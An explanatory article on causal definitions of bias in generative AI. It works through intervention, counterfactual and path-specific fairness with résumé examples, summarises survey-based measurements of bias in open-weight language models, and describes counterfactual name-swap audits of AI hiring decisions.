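# Causal definitions of bias in generative models, and removing it by changing inputs or by retraining

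## What it means for an attribute to cause a biased output

A generative model, such as a chatbot or image generator, produces text, images or other material in response to an input, usually a written request called a prompt. People call such a model biased for several reasons. In the causal sense, a model is biased if changing a single attribute, such as an applicant's race or a product's brand, changes its output. The attribute may be sensitive, meaning a trait such as race, sex, age or dialect that should not affect the output in the case at hand, or commercial, such as a brand, a supplier or whether somebody paid. To remove the effect, developers can alter the input each time someone uses the model, or change the model itself through further training. Comparing these remedies requires a definition of "effect", which researchers take from the statistics of cause and effect.

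### The model as an equation

Most generative models give different answers to the same request. Dobriban (2025), in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*, a review written for statisticians, describes a generative model as a way to sample an output from a probability distribution that depends on the input. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, write out the steps for a language model, which produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step a neural network takes the prompt and the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token. A sampler then combines those probabilities with random noise and picks one token, which joins the text, and the cycle repeats. All the chance sits in the noise, and the noise is independent of the prompt. In one line:

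output = f(prompt, noise; weights)

The weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how a model turns an input into an output. They come after the semicolon because they stay constant while the model runs. The same prompt, noise and weights always give the same output. The equation also applies to image generators, with an image on the left-hand side.

### Causal diagrams and interventions

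A structural causal model is a set of such equations, one for each variable being studied. In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl in giving it four parts: the observed variables, the background variables determined outside the model, a function that determines each observed variable, and a probability distribution over the background variables. The model can be drawn as a causal diagram, with an arrow from one variable to another wherever the function for the second takes the first as an argument. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than including one, because it rules out a direct influence that an arrow would only allow for.

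In a causal diagram, a confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlated even if neither affects the other. A mediator is a variable on the path from a cause to an outcome. For example, race may affect income through education, in which case education is a mediator.

An intervention, written do(A=a), deletes the equation for A, puts the constant a in its place and leaves every other equation alone. Observing that A equals a is a different matter. Observation picks out the cases in which A happened to take that value, together with everything that tends to come along with it. The effect of an attribute A on an output score Y is then

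effect = E[Y | do(A=a1)] − E[Y | do(A=a0)]

where E is an average over the noise and over whatever collection of prompts the tester has chosen. Y can be any number computed from the output: a rating, the probability of a certain word, or simply 1 if a picture contains a logo and 0 if it does not.

A small hiring example (the numbers are invented) makes the difference between the two readings visible. A firm asks a language model to score résumés from 0 to 100, and the model's average score happens to follow this rule:

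score = 40 + 30 × (long experience) − 4 × (name typical of group B)

Half the résumés come from group A and half from group B. In group A, 70% of applicants have long experience, compared with 30% in group B. The average score is 40 + 21 = 61 for group A and 40 + 9 − 4 = 45 for group B, so the observed gap is −16 points.

Now the analyst puts a group B name on every résumé and changes nothing else. Half of the pool has long experience, so the average score is 40 + 15 − 4 = 51. With a group A name on every résumé, it is 55. The effect of the name is therefore −4 points, a quarter of the 16-point gap, and the other 12 points come from experience. Each applicant's background determines both their name and their work history, so it confounds the relationship between name and score. When the analyst overwrites the name, it no longer depends on the applicant's background.

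Observed gaps can also understate an attribute's effect. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, construct a case with an effect but no observed gap. An automated system decides which teachers a school district will fire, and critics suspect that it is more likely to fire teachers whose classes started the year at a low level. The school's neighborhood is a confounder because it affects both the starting level of the class and the firing decision. The observed firing rate is 5.8% for teachers with low-starting classes and for those with high-starting ones. Under intervention, however, the system would fire 13% of teachers if they all had low-starting classes and 4.4% if they all had high-starting ones. The difference comes from high-income neighborhoods, where the system fires a quarter of the teachers with low-starting classes.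 Such classes are rare there, so these firings have little effect on the observed average.

### What exactly the intervention changes

Sometimes the gap and the effect are equal. Plečko and Bareinboim model admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, where men had a higher admission rate than women. In their equations, 70% of men and 50% of women apply to science departments, which admit 80% of applicants. The rest apply to the arts and humanities, which admit 10%. The admission rate is therefore 59% for men and 45% for women, a gap of 14 points. The equation for admission contains no term for gender, but the effect of gender by the formula above is also 14 points, because setting gender changes the choice of department, which changes the odds of admission. Department is thus a mediator, and the direct effect of gender on admission is zero. The formula doesn't settle whether an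 effect that runs entirely through a mediator counts as bias, which is a matter of judgment.

The résumé example has the same ambiguity. There the attribute was the name on the page. If it had been the applicant's membership of a group, including the effects of membership on a career, experience would have been a mediator and the effect would have been −16 (provided nothing else caused both group and experience). Both numbers are correct, but they measure the effects of different changes, so a claim that "race affects the output" is incomplete without specifying what the tester would change. For a generative model, the natural choice is the text of the input. *Exploring Causal Effect of Social Bias on Faithfulness Hallucinations* (2025) requires a valid test to modify only those parts of a text that correspond to the attribute, such as a character's gender or age.

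Testing a model has a major advantage over studying human decisions, because a tester can run the model with the same applicant described as a man and as a woman. Nobody can observe a real applicant as both, so Makhlouf and colleagues have to assume the missing outcomes in an example with 24 job applicants.

Two runs may differ by chance even with identical prompts. Averaging over many runs deals with this, and the effect formula requires only the average. A tester who wants to know what one particular output would have been must also reuse the noise that produced it. The result is a counterfactual, and *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) stresses that it differs from an intervention. Chatzi and colleagues obtain counterfactuals by having the sampler add a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and pick the token with the largest sum; the rerun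 uses the same random numbers. They acknowledge that different sampling rules can produce identical probabilities but different counterfactuals, so the answer for a single output depends partly on the rule, although the average effect does not.

The researchers tested the method on fictional census records generated by Llama 3 8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. The records included 114 people with a non-zero income. The researchers switched each person's sex in the text and had the model regenerate what followed, holding the noise fixed. Income stayed the same or fell for most of the men when they were changed to women, and stayed the same or rose for most of the women when they were changed to men. The researchers call the effect moderate. The result is useful because the effect was not visible in the original records, where men and women had exactly the same median income.

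### Two questions that both go by the name of bias

In every example so far, the attribute was in the input. Dobriban gives one from earlier work on gender: "The doctor called the nurse because he was late. Who was late?" The tester replaces "he" with "she" and measures how much the probability of the answer "nurse" changes. The same test works with a name on a résumé. The effect formula applies to these cases without modification because the tester can change the attribute directly.

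In much of what people call bias, the prompt does not mention the attribute but the output contains it anyway. *CIDER* (Shen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes image generators that add an Apple logo when asked for an ordinary laptop, a tendency known as brand bias. For sensitive attributes, Stanford HAI's *Demographic Stereotypes* (2023) reports tests with prompts that began "a photo of the face of" and continued with a description that named no race, gender or nationality. The researchers generated 100 images and examined them for stereotypes. *From Unlearning to UNBRANDING* (2025), a benchmark for keeping trademarks out of generated images, includes prompts that name a brand ("BMW car") and prompts that only hint at one ("German car"). A BMW badge is the model's own addition only when the prompt does not name the brand.

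The effect formula cannot be applied when the request is just for a laptop, because the input contains no brand to set to a1 or a0. Replacing "laptop" with "toaster" would only measure the effect of the word "laptop". The tester can still measure how often the brand appears in the outputs, but has to compare that frequency with some target to determine whether it is biased.

skew = P(output shows brand b | prompt) − target share of b

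Suppose 60 of 100 images generated from generic laptop requests show the Apple logo. The skew is 60 points if the target is no logos, but the same images have a skew of 45 points if the target is the brand's share of laptops in use and that share is 15%. Causal theory does not determine which target to use, and the literature contains several. In the gender example, Dobriban treats bias as a departure from a desired behavior, which is that men and women appear equally often. OpenAI, the company behind the DALL·E image generators, said in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* (2022) that it wanted images of people to reflect "the diversity of the world's population". For a prompt such as "firefighter", that target differs from the make-up of actual fire brigades.

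In *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Plečko (2026) subtracts the disparity between groups in real-world survey data from the disparity in data that the model generates. He treats generative models separately because they can generate people's education and income as well as the outcome, and can therefore get any of the relations among them wrong, whereas an ordinary predictive system supplies only one outcome for real people. The comparison is informative, but a model that reproduced every unjust disparity in the survey data would show a difference of zero.

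Shen and colleagues describe the laptop problem in causal terms, treating the training data as a confounder of prompt and image. This is hard to reconcile with the equation at the start. Training data shapes the weights, and through them the image, but it does not affect a prompt that a tester has chosen. On this reading, the data causes the skew but is not a confounder. Testing its influence would require changing the data and retraining the model.

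### Where each remedy acts

The one-line equation also shows what the two remedies have to work with. An input intervention is a function g that rewrites the prompt at the time of use and leaves the weights as they are. Retraining, in the broad sense that runs from further training on chosen examples to editing the weights directly, leaves the prompt alone and changes f itself:

input intervention: output = f(g(prompt), noise; weights)

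retraining: output = f(prompt, noise; new weights)

OpenAI's 2022 change to DALL·E 2 is an early public example of g. The company wrote that it applied the technique "at the system level" when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, and that users became 12 times more likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds. It did not explain the mechanism in the announcement, but a spokesperson told *New Scientist* that OpenAI modified the prompts, according to an article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes checks on whether a step called prompt expansion correctly added details of gender and race.

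What users meet, then, is a model with other machinery around it, and an attribute can have one effect in the bare model (the model-level effect) and another in the whole product (the system-level effect). The résumé scorer shows how far apart they can be. Suppose the firm adds a g that deletes the name before the model receives the résumé, and suppose the model gives nameless résumés an average of 53:

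- Model alone: 51 with a group B name, 55 with a group A name, effect −4.
- Whole system: 53 with a group B name, 53 with a group A name, effect 0.

The zero effect is real, and it is the one that matters to an applicant to this firm. But the model's weights have not changed, so another firm that uses the same model without the deletion step still gets an effect of −4. A product may also have an effect that the bare model lacks, such as a commercial effect from hidden instructions that favor a paying supplier.

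Filters and post-processing limit what a test of a product can establish about the model inside it. Shen and colleagues left DALL·E out of their brand experiments because these layers often removed branded content before they could study it. They could have learned little about the model from finding no logos. Current products have more such layers. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), which covers unsafe content and not demographic or brand bias, reports results on prompts designed to elicit violations. With the GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst model, 77.0% of these prompts led to a safe image, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% produced an unsafe image that would have reached the user. Someone who counted only the unsafe images that reached the user would get about 1% and could not tell how much of that low figure was due to the model's weights.

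## Choosing which causal effect counts as bias

In the résumé example, the effect was −4 points when the attribute was the name on the page. It was −16 when the attribute was membership of the group, including whatever membership does to a career. Researchers have proposed several definitions of bias that would settle which number matters. Most are versions of one formula, which *PC-Fairness* (2019) gives in roughly this form for a yes-or-no outcome Y:

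effect = P(Y(a1 along π, a0 elsewhere) = 1 | o) − P(Y(a0) = 1 | o)

Here a0 and a1 are two values of the attribute, and Y(a0) is the outcome that would occur if the attribute were a0. The set π contains paths in the causal diagram from the attribute to the outcome, and o contains the facts that pick out the people of interest. Defining bias therefore requires choosing the paths and the people. If π contains every path and o is empty, the formula gives the total effect, which is the difference between do(A=a1) and do(A=a0) from the previous section.

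### Splitting the observed gap

One more variable in the résumé example is enough to make the definitions disagree. Suppose that group B is younger on average because of past migration, and that younger people have had less time to gain experience. (The numbers are again invented.)

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants who are older | 60% | 20% |
| Long experience among older applicants | 90% | 70% |
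| Long experience among younger applicants | 40% | 20% |
| Long experience overall | 70% | 30% |
| Average score | 61 | 45 |

The scoring rule is the same as before: 40 points, plus 30 for long experience, minus 4 for a name typical of group B. Age is not an effect of belonging to group B, but it goes along with membership and affects experience, so it acts as a confounder. Experience is a mediator, W. With a0 for group A and a1 for group B, the observed gap splits into direct, indirect and spurious effects:

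direct = E[Y(a1, W(a0)) | a0] − E[Y(a0) | a0]

indirect = E[Y(a1) | a0] − E[Y(a1, W(a0)) | a0]

spurious = E[Y(a1) | a1] − E[Y(a1) | a0]

The expression Y(a1, W(a0)) means the score a person would get if they were in group B but had the experience they would have had in group A.

If the members of group A had group B names but kept their own experience, their average score would fall by 4 points, which is the direct effect. If they also had the experience they would have had in group B at the same ages, the share with long experience would fall from 70% to 50%, lowering the average by another 6 points, which is the indirect effect. Their average would then be 51, while the real members of group B average 45. The remaining 6 points are the spurious effect, which arises because group B is younger.

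The three effects add up to −16, and they always add up to the observed gap, because the intermediate terms cancel. (Papers in this field often define the indirect and spurious effects for the reverse change, from a1 to a0, so that analysts have to subtract them. The signs here are the ones that add.)

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, put every path into π and a description of one individual into o. A prediction Y is fair to a person with attribute a and other features x if, for every outcome y and every alternative value a′,

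P(Y(a) = y | x, a) = P(Y(a′) = y | x, a)

They compute the right-hand side in three steps. First, they use what they know about the person to infer the background variables that the diagram treats as given, such as talent or luck. Then they set the attribute to a′. Finally, they recompute everything the attribute affects, keeping the same background variables.

They insist on looking at the effect on each individual because opposite effects can cancel in an average. Suppose a scorer adds 5 points for a group B name on applications for sales jobs and subtracts 5 on applications for engineering jobs, with half of the applicants in each. The total effect of the name is zero, although the name changes every score.

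But this choice requires stronger assumptions. Suppose we want to know whether an older member of group A with long experience would also have had it as a member of group B. According to the table, 90% of older applicants in group A have long experience, compared with 70% in group B. If nobody gains experience by belonging to group B, the probability that she would also have had it there is 70/90, or 78%. But if the 10% who lack it in group A would all have had it in group B, the probability is only 60/90, or 67%. We can't tell from data which assumption is right, because each person is observed in only one group. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions are in general impossible to falsify, even with experiments on every variable.

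One way to guarantee counterfactual fairness is to use only inputs that the attribute does not affect. In the résumé case that leaves age. A scorer that gave 60 points to older applicants and 45 to younger ones would be counterfactually fair, and the averages would still be 54 for group A and 48 for group B. (Whether an employer may lawfully score people by age is another matter.)

Leaving a protected attribute such as race out of a model's inputs does not guarantee fair predictions. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. An insurer that looks only at the color of the car will overcharge members of that race. In a linear version of the example, with color = α × race + β × aggression,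 the insurer can recover aggression as (color − α × race)/β, which requires knowing the driver's race.

The researchers also applied their definition to predicting first-year grades, using survey data about 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. The typical error was 0.873 for a model that used everything, including race and sex, and 0.894 for one that used test scores and earlier grades but not race or sex. Two counterfactually fair models had errors of 0.918 and 0.929, a modest increase of about 5 to 6% over the unrestricted model. However, the fairness of those two models depends on the diagram the researchers assumed.

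### Allowed paths and proxies

Counterfactual fairness treats an effect along any causal path as unfair. *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) counts only effects along paths that domain experts judge to be unfair. For example, gender may affect hiring through the result of a fitness test, and this path may be acceptable for construction work but discriminatory for accounting.

They find support in a 1996 opinion of a US appeals court. The question in a discrimination case, according to the court, is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". If W stands for the characteristics that matter for the job, this comparison is the natural direct effect:

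E[Y(a1, W(a0))] − E[Y(a0)]

An employer who also wanted to rule out some indirect paths would add them to the calculation. In a linear model, the effect along a path is the product of the coefficients on its arrows. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, work through a case with two mediators, M and L, where M affects L and both affect the outcome. They assume that the attribute's influence on M is unfair and its influence on L is fair. The effect to remove is then

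(A→Y) + (A→M) × [(M→Y) + (M→L) × (L→Y)]

where each arrow stands for its coefficient. L therefore needs a correction even though the attribute's own arrow into L is acceptable, because some of the unfairness in M has leaked into it. If biased promotions raised some people's later salaries, for instance, salary history would carry part of the bias.

Nabi and Shpitser average over tainted mediators. Chiappa and Gillam object that this discards information specific to each applicant. In the résumé case, if the firm judged the path through experience to be unfair, averaging would give the same score to everyone of the same age and group. Chiappa and Gillam prefer to keep each person's own record and subtract the unfair effect. Subtracting it would raise group B's average from 45 to 55 and leave only the 6-point gap due to age.

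Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, label variables instead of paths. A resolving variable is one that the attribute influences in a way the analyst accepts. A proxy reveals the attribute and, in the analyst's view, should not affect the decision. Unresolved discrimination exists if a path runs from the attribute to the outcome without passing through a resolving variable. Proxy discrimination is absent if, for all values p and p′ of the proxy,

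P(Y | do(proxy=p)) = P(Y | do(proxy=p′))

This condition is appealing partly because replacing a name is easy, while it is hard to specify what an intervention on race alone would be. Swapping the names on the résumés in the previous section was a test for proxy discrimination.

The two conditions differ in which paths they accept by default. On what Kilbertus and colleagues call the skeptic viewpoint, every path is suspect until someone justifies it. On the benevolent viewpoint, every path is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy. Suppose the firm has formed no view about experience. The effect that counts as bias is then −10 on the skeptic viewpoint and −4 on the benevolent one, because the name is the only proxy.

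### The judgment behind each choice

The definitions give different answers for the same scorer because they rest on different views of what an applicant is owed.

| Definition of bias | Size in the résumé case | Judgment it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Any observed gap | −16 | The groups' averages ought to be equal, whatever made them differ |
| Total effect | −10 | Members of the group should not lose by belonging to it, on average; a gap due to age is acceptable |
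| Counterfactual fairness | −10 on average | No individual's score should depend on membership, and gains for some people do not make up for losses to others |
| Path-specific, with experience allowed | −4 | An employer may reward experience even if people had unequal chances to gain it |
| Proxy, with the name as proxy | −4 | Only a reaction to the sign of membership is wrong |

Researchers who use the same mathematics can still disagree about which causal paths are unfair. In the simplified model of admissions at Berkeley, gender affected admission only through the applicant's choice of department. Chiappa and Gillam describe that effect as not unfair. Kusner and colleagues also accept it, arguing that the choice was the applicant's and that "free-will overrides whatever possible cultural background conditions" lay behind it. Chiappa and Isaac (2019), in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint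 on Fairness*, are more cautious. They write that the path might be fair in terms of the college's responsibility but unfair in terms of society's if discouragement had kept women away from certain departments. In their view, the college itself would be at fault if it lowered admission rates for the departments that women chose more often.

I find no way to settle this from admissions data, and neither do they, because the causal diagram has the same arrows whichever view is right.

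Where the law applies, it determines some of these choices. Plečko and Bareinboim connect the direct effect with the US doctrine of disparate treatment, which prohibits using the protected attribute in the decision. The doctrine of disparate impact covers practices that look neutral but have unequal results, so indirect and spurious effects can count as bias too. An employer can defend the use of a variable by showing business necessity, meaning that the variable is relevant to the job. *Mind the Gap* (2024) therefore requires the effect along any pathway that business necessity does not cover to be zero.

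### A switch for every mechanism

These definitions come from work on systems that predict one outcome for real people, but a generative model can make up a person's features as well as the outcome.

Plečko handles this, in the 2026 paper that compares models with survey data, by adding a switch S to the causal diagram. The switch has a separate setting for each of three mechanisms. One produces the attribute and the confounders, another the mediators, and the last the outcome. At 0 the real world supplies the mechanism, and at 1 the generative model does:

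A, Z ← f_AZ(noise; S)

W ← f_W(A, Z, noise; S)

Y ← f_Y(A, Z, W, noise; S)

Here Z stands for the confounders. An ordinary predictive system replaces only the mechanism for Y.

Let DE(0,0,1) be the direct effect when the settings for A and Z, for W and for Y are 0, 0 and 1. Plečko's Theorem 1 breaks down the difference between the gap in the model and the gap in the real world. It equals the change in the direct effect plus the changes in the indirect and spurious effects. Each of these changes is itself a sum of three steps. For the direct effect:

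DE(1,1,1) − DE(0,0,0) = [DE(0,0,1) − DE(0,0,0)] + [DE(0,1,1) − DE(0,0,1)] + [DE(1,1,1) − DE(0,1,1)]

The proof is short, since the intermediate terms cancel. The steps let an analyst locate a distortion, which may arise when the model assigns an outcome to a person whose circumstances are known, when it makes up the circumstances, or when it makes up the mix of people. The sizes of the steps depend on the order of replacement. Plečko's order is practical because every stage needs only survey rows and text from the model, while other orders would require him to estimate real-world mechanisms from limited data.

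He collects the data with prompts that ask for a story. Each prompt describes the population, for example adults living in the United States in 2023, and asks for fewer than 200 words that mention every listed fact once. It gives some facts and lists the permitted values for the others:

- For stage (0,0,1), a survey row supplies everything except the outcome.
- For stage (0,1,1), the row supplies only the attribute and the confounders.
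- For stage (1,1,1), the prompt supplies nothing beyond the description of the population.

A second model, Llama 3.3 70B, then reads each story and answers a multiple-choice question about each missing fact. Plečko records the option it gives the highest probability. He checked 140 of these answers by hand. In 4.9% of cases the story was too vague to tell, and in the rest Llama agreed with him 96.4% of the time. That is good agreement, but many of the effects are only a few points, and he reports the accuracy for all groups together. If Llama misread stories about one group more often than another, the errors could look like an effect.

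### Results from three surveys

Plečko drew 8,192 rows from each of three US surveys conducted in 2023, using two to compare minority (African American or Hispanic) respondents with White respondents and the third to compare employed women with employed men. The table gives the real-world effects in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. A positive number means the outcome is more common among minority respondents or women.

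| Survey and outcome | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use survey: monthly marijuana use | −3.8 ± 1.8 | +0.2 ± 0.7 | +1.8 ± 1.0 |
| Health survey: diabetes | +5.7 ± 2.0 | +2.7 ± 1.3 | −5.2 ± 1.3 |
| Census survey: income below $50,000 | +10.4 ± 1.9 | +0.3 ± 1.3 | +0.5 ± 2.7 |

Plečko tested ten open-weight models, whose weights can be downloaded, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Closed models would have cost too much, so the results do not cover the leading commercial systems. Each model has 27 effects, because direct, indirect and spurious effects are each measured at three stages in three surveys. He calls an effect amplified if it has the same sign as in the real world but is larger, dampened if it has the same sign but is smaller, and reversed if the sign is different.

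He reports that each model amplified 15 to 44% of the effects that put minorities or women at a disadvantage, and reversed 7 to 44%. (All the percentages are multiples of 1/27, which suggests that they cover every effect, including those that run in the group's favor.) The counts also ignore the margins of error. Three of the nine real-world effects in the table are indistinguishable from zero, so a third of the labels rely on a baseline whose sign is uncertain. I would take the counts as evidence that models often depart from the survey data, but not as a precise rate.

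Models from the same developer were no more alike than other models. Qwen 3.5 27B had the highest share of reversals, 44%, while Qwen 3.5 9B had one of the lowest, 7%. Plečko measured the distance between models' sets of effects and found an average of 0.80 within families, compared with 0.76 expected by chance (p = 0.62). With so few families, the test could easily miss a real resemblance. Still, an auditor who has tested one model has little reason to assume that the result holds for another in the same family.

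### The marijuana example

Plečko's most detailed case is Google's Gemma 3 27B on the drug use survey. The confounders are age and sex, and the mediators are education and income.

| Mechanisms supplied by Gemma | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (survey data) | −3.8 ± 1.8 | +0.2 ± 0.7 | +1.8 ± 1.0 | −1.8 |
| Outcome | −1.8 ± 2.7 | −1.1 ± 1.2 | +3.7 | +0.8 |
| Outcome and mediators | +4.3 ± 2.9 | −0.4 ± 1.8 | +6.7 ± 3.2 | +10.6 |
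| All | −1.0 ± 8.3 | +1.0 ± 4.9 | +5.8 ± 8.9 | +5.8 |

(The +3.7 is the real-world value plus the shift of 1.9 ± 3.2 points that Plečko reports for that step.)

In the survey, minority respondents were 1.8 points less likely than White respondents to use marijuana monthly. When Gemma made up people's education, income and marijuana use, minority characters were 10.6 points more likely to use it. How much of that gap is racial bias depends on the definition. If any gap counts, the bias is 10.6 points. If only the direct and indirect effects count, it is 3.9 points, and if only the direct effect counts, it is 4.3. Most of the gap is spurious, meaning that it reflects differences in age and sex between the two groups. Gemma linked age and sex to marijuana use more strongly than they are linked in the survey.

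The direct effect changes sign when Gemma supplies education and income, even though it is meant to bypass both. This is possible because the direct effect is an average over people with different levels of education and income. If race affects Gemma's stories more at some levels than at others, changing how many people are at each level changes the average. This could not happen in the résumé example, because a group B name lowered the score by 4 points whatever the applicant's experience.

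The stages also correspond to different uses. Supplying a full profile and asking only for the outcome, as a company might, is close to the second row of the table, where the direct effect is −1.8 ± 2.7 and could well be zero. Supplying age, sex and race and asking for the rest corresponds to the third row, where the stereotype appears. When Gemma generates everything, the intervals are nearly three times as wide as in the third row and none of the effects is significant. Plečko also picked this case from 270 estimates, so chance may explain part of the result. Even so, the direct effect moved by 8.1 points between the first row and the third, which is large compared with either margin of error.

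### What the comparison depends on

The real-world estimates depend on the causal diagram being correct. Plečko has to assume that education and income are the mediators and that nothing unmeasured affects both them and marijuana use, but neighborhood might well do so. A "direct" effect also includes everything that does not pass through the listed mediators. The 5.7-point direct effect for diabetes excludes effects through education, income, body mass index and exercise, but would include effects through access to doctors. If the survey had measured access, some of the direct effect would have become indirect, and the measured bias would have been smaller under a definition that counts only direct effects, even though the world was the same.

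More data would not remove this dependence. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no criterion based only on the observed distribution can determine in general whether unresolved discrimination exists, because different diagrams can produce the same data. When the data and diagram do not determine the unfair effect, Nabi and Shpitser would rather admit failure and wait for a better method than apply a correction that might preserve discrimination.

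The model's side of the comparison is better justified when the tester writes the facts into the prompt, since that is an intervention. But when the model generates both income and marijuana use, it does so in a single story and doesn't have to generate income first. The order in the diagram may then not match the order in the text.

A model's bias in stories may also differ from its bias in decisions. Plečko warns that stereotypes in stories may carry over into tasks such as risk scoring, but he did not test this. A model might write a minority character as a marijuana user and still score real applicants without regard to race, or it might write stories without the stereotype and score applicants differently by race. Finding out how a model treats applicants requires testing it on applications.

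A model can match the survey data and still be unfair. If a firm used it to suggest salaries, the suggestions would reproduce the 10.4-point direct effect of sex on low income. Crime records raise the same problem. Chiappa and Isaac point out that police patrols in the United States concentrate on certain neighborhoods, often with many non-white residents, so arrest data partly reflect where the police were. A model that predicted arrests perfectly would reproduce the effect of those patrol patterns.

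Sometimes, though, the user needs the model to match the world. With Qwen 3.5 27B's outcome mechanism, the direct effect of race on diabetes falls from 5.7 points to 0.2 ± 2.1. This makes the model fair by the direct-effect definition but inaccurate about who has diabetes in the United States. A clinic that relied on it could underestimate the risk to minority patients.

In *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026) therefore start from the real population and ask the user which effects to remove. In their example, an analyst needs fictional applicants to test an employment service. She supplies their sex and age, and the system generates their education, employment and salary. She wants no direct effect of sex on employment or salary but accepts effects that pass through education. The method alters the population's distribution to fit these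 choices and generates applicants from the altered distribution.

Some moral positions are harder to apply than others. The method's basic guarantee holds only if, for each mediator the analyst accepts, she also accepts every cause of that mediator that sex affects. She can accept education alone, but if she accepts employment without accepting education, which affects employment, the data may not be enough to determine the effect to remove unless she makes stronger assumptions.

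The method also covers requests to infer a cause from its effects, which Plečko's earlier framework left out. A user might describe a 40-year-old with a bachelor's degree, a full-time job and a salary of $52,000, and ask the model to fill in the person's sex. Okanović and colleagues first remove the chosen effects from the population, then look up how often people with that description are men or women. If they used the unaltered population, the pay gap the analyst had asked them to remove would help determine the answer.

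## Changing the attribute in a prompt and measuring the effect

The standard way to test how a model treats job applicants comes from experiments on human employers. In a 2004 study, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, some with names typical of Black Americans and others with names typical of White Americans. Résumés with White names received 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points, according to Gao, Jiang and Yan's *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026). Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies and found a gap of 1.6 points within employers. Social scientists widely regard such audit studies as the gold standard for detecting discrimination, according to *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025).

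With a language model, the procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a signal of the attribute, such as a name.
2. Write counterfactual pairs, meaning inputs that are alike except for the signal.
3. Run the model on both versions in separate conversations.
4. Turn each output into a number.
5. Average the differences and estimate the uncertainty of the average.

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, followed these steps with the résumés and interview transcripts of 801 people who had applied for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They replaced the name, title and pronouns to make eight versions of each application, one for each combination of two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. They also removed details that could contradict the new identity, such as a mention of a husband. Eight models then rated each version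 from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire").

On average, the models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than White ones. With the original applications, GPT-3.5 also gave the top rating to a larger share of women and of Black and Hispanic applicants, but those applicants might have been better qualified, so this result could not show the effect of race or gender.

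### Choosing a signal

No signal changes only one thing.

| Signal | Advantage | What else it may change |
|---|---|---|
| Stated label, such as "a Black woman" | Leaves no doubt about the attribute | The model may recognize a test of fairness |
| Name | Appears on almost every application | Apparent class, age, region or education |
| Pronoun or title | Makes gender explicit | "Mrs." also indicates marriage |
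| Dialect | Occurs naturally in free text | Apparent formality or schooling |
| College or membership | Occurs on real résumés | May be a real qualification |

Names are the most common choice, but they signal several things at once. Parents' choices vary with income, region and decade, so a pair such as Emily and Lakisha may differ in apparent class and age as well as race. Colleges are even harder to use because they also differ in selectivity. Gaebler and colleagues kept college from acting as a signal by randomly assigning every version one of three similarly ranked Texas universities. Otherwise, a historically Black college or a women's college could have revealed the original applicant's identity. With dialect, the measured gap also depends on how the tester asks, and is larger when a model rates two texts side by side.

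In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate a salary. Every model gave the male version a higher average estimate, by 1 to 3%. But the male and female versions differed in wording as well as name. A man might be "decisive" where a woman was "empathetic", because the researchers wanted to imitate the way people often describe men and women. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gap came from the name and how much from the wording.

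To separate the two, they added versions of 300 of the résumés, combining a man's name, title and pronouns with the wording for women, and the reverse. The table shows the percentage effect on estimated salary when four of the models acted in the role of an ordinary recruiter.

| Model | Name, title and pronouns | Wording | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41 (not significant) | +1.03 | +0.62 |
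| DeepSeek | +1.47 | +1.03 | +2.50 |
| Llama | +1.33 | +2.34 | +3.67 |
| Mistral | +1.19 | +2.48 | +3.67 |

A tester who changed everything at once in GPT-4o-mini's prompts would have concluded that the model favors men, although the name, title and pronouns had no detectable effect on their own.

### Using many names

A model may have associations specific to one name, such as a celebrity who shares it. Using many names for each group averages these out. Gaebler and colleagues used 20 pairs of first and last names per group, and Keita and colleagues used at least 670 full names per group. But averaging can't remove an association that the names share. If most names typical of group B also suggest a lower income, adding more of them won't weaken that association. The tester then has to find names with similar class associations across groups, or state the applicant's background in both versions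 of the prompt.

The names also have to be treated as a sample in the analysis. A mixed model, a regression with random terms for the things the tester sampled, can do this. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested five language models on 60 Japanese-style résumés with 12 pairs of male and female first names, all with the surname Sato. Leaving out some other terms, their equation was

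score = b₀ + b₁ × female + u(résumé) + v(model) + w(name pair) + error

Here u, v and w account for some résumés, models and name pairs scoring higher than others, and b₁ is the effect of a female name. The estimate of b₁ is 0.162 points on a ten-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.121 to 0.203.

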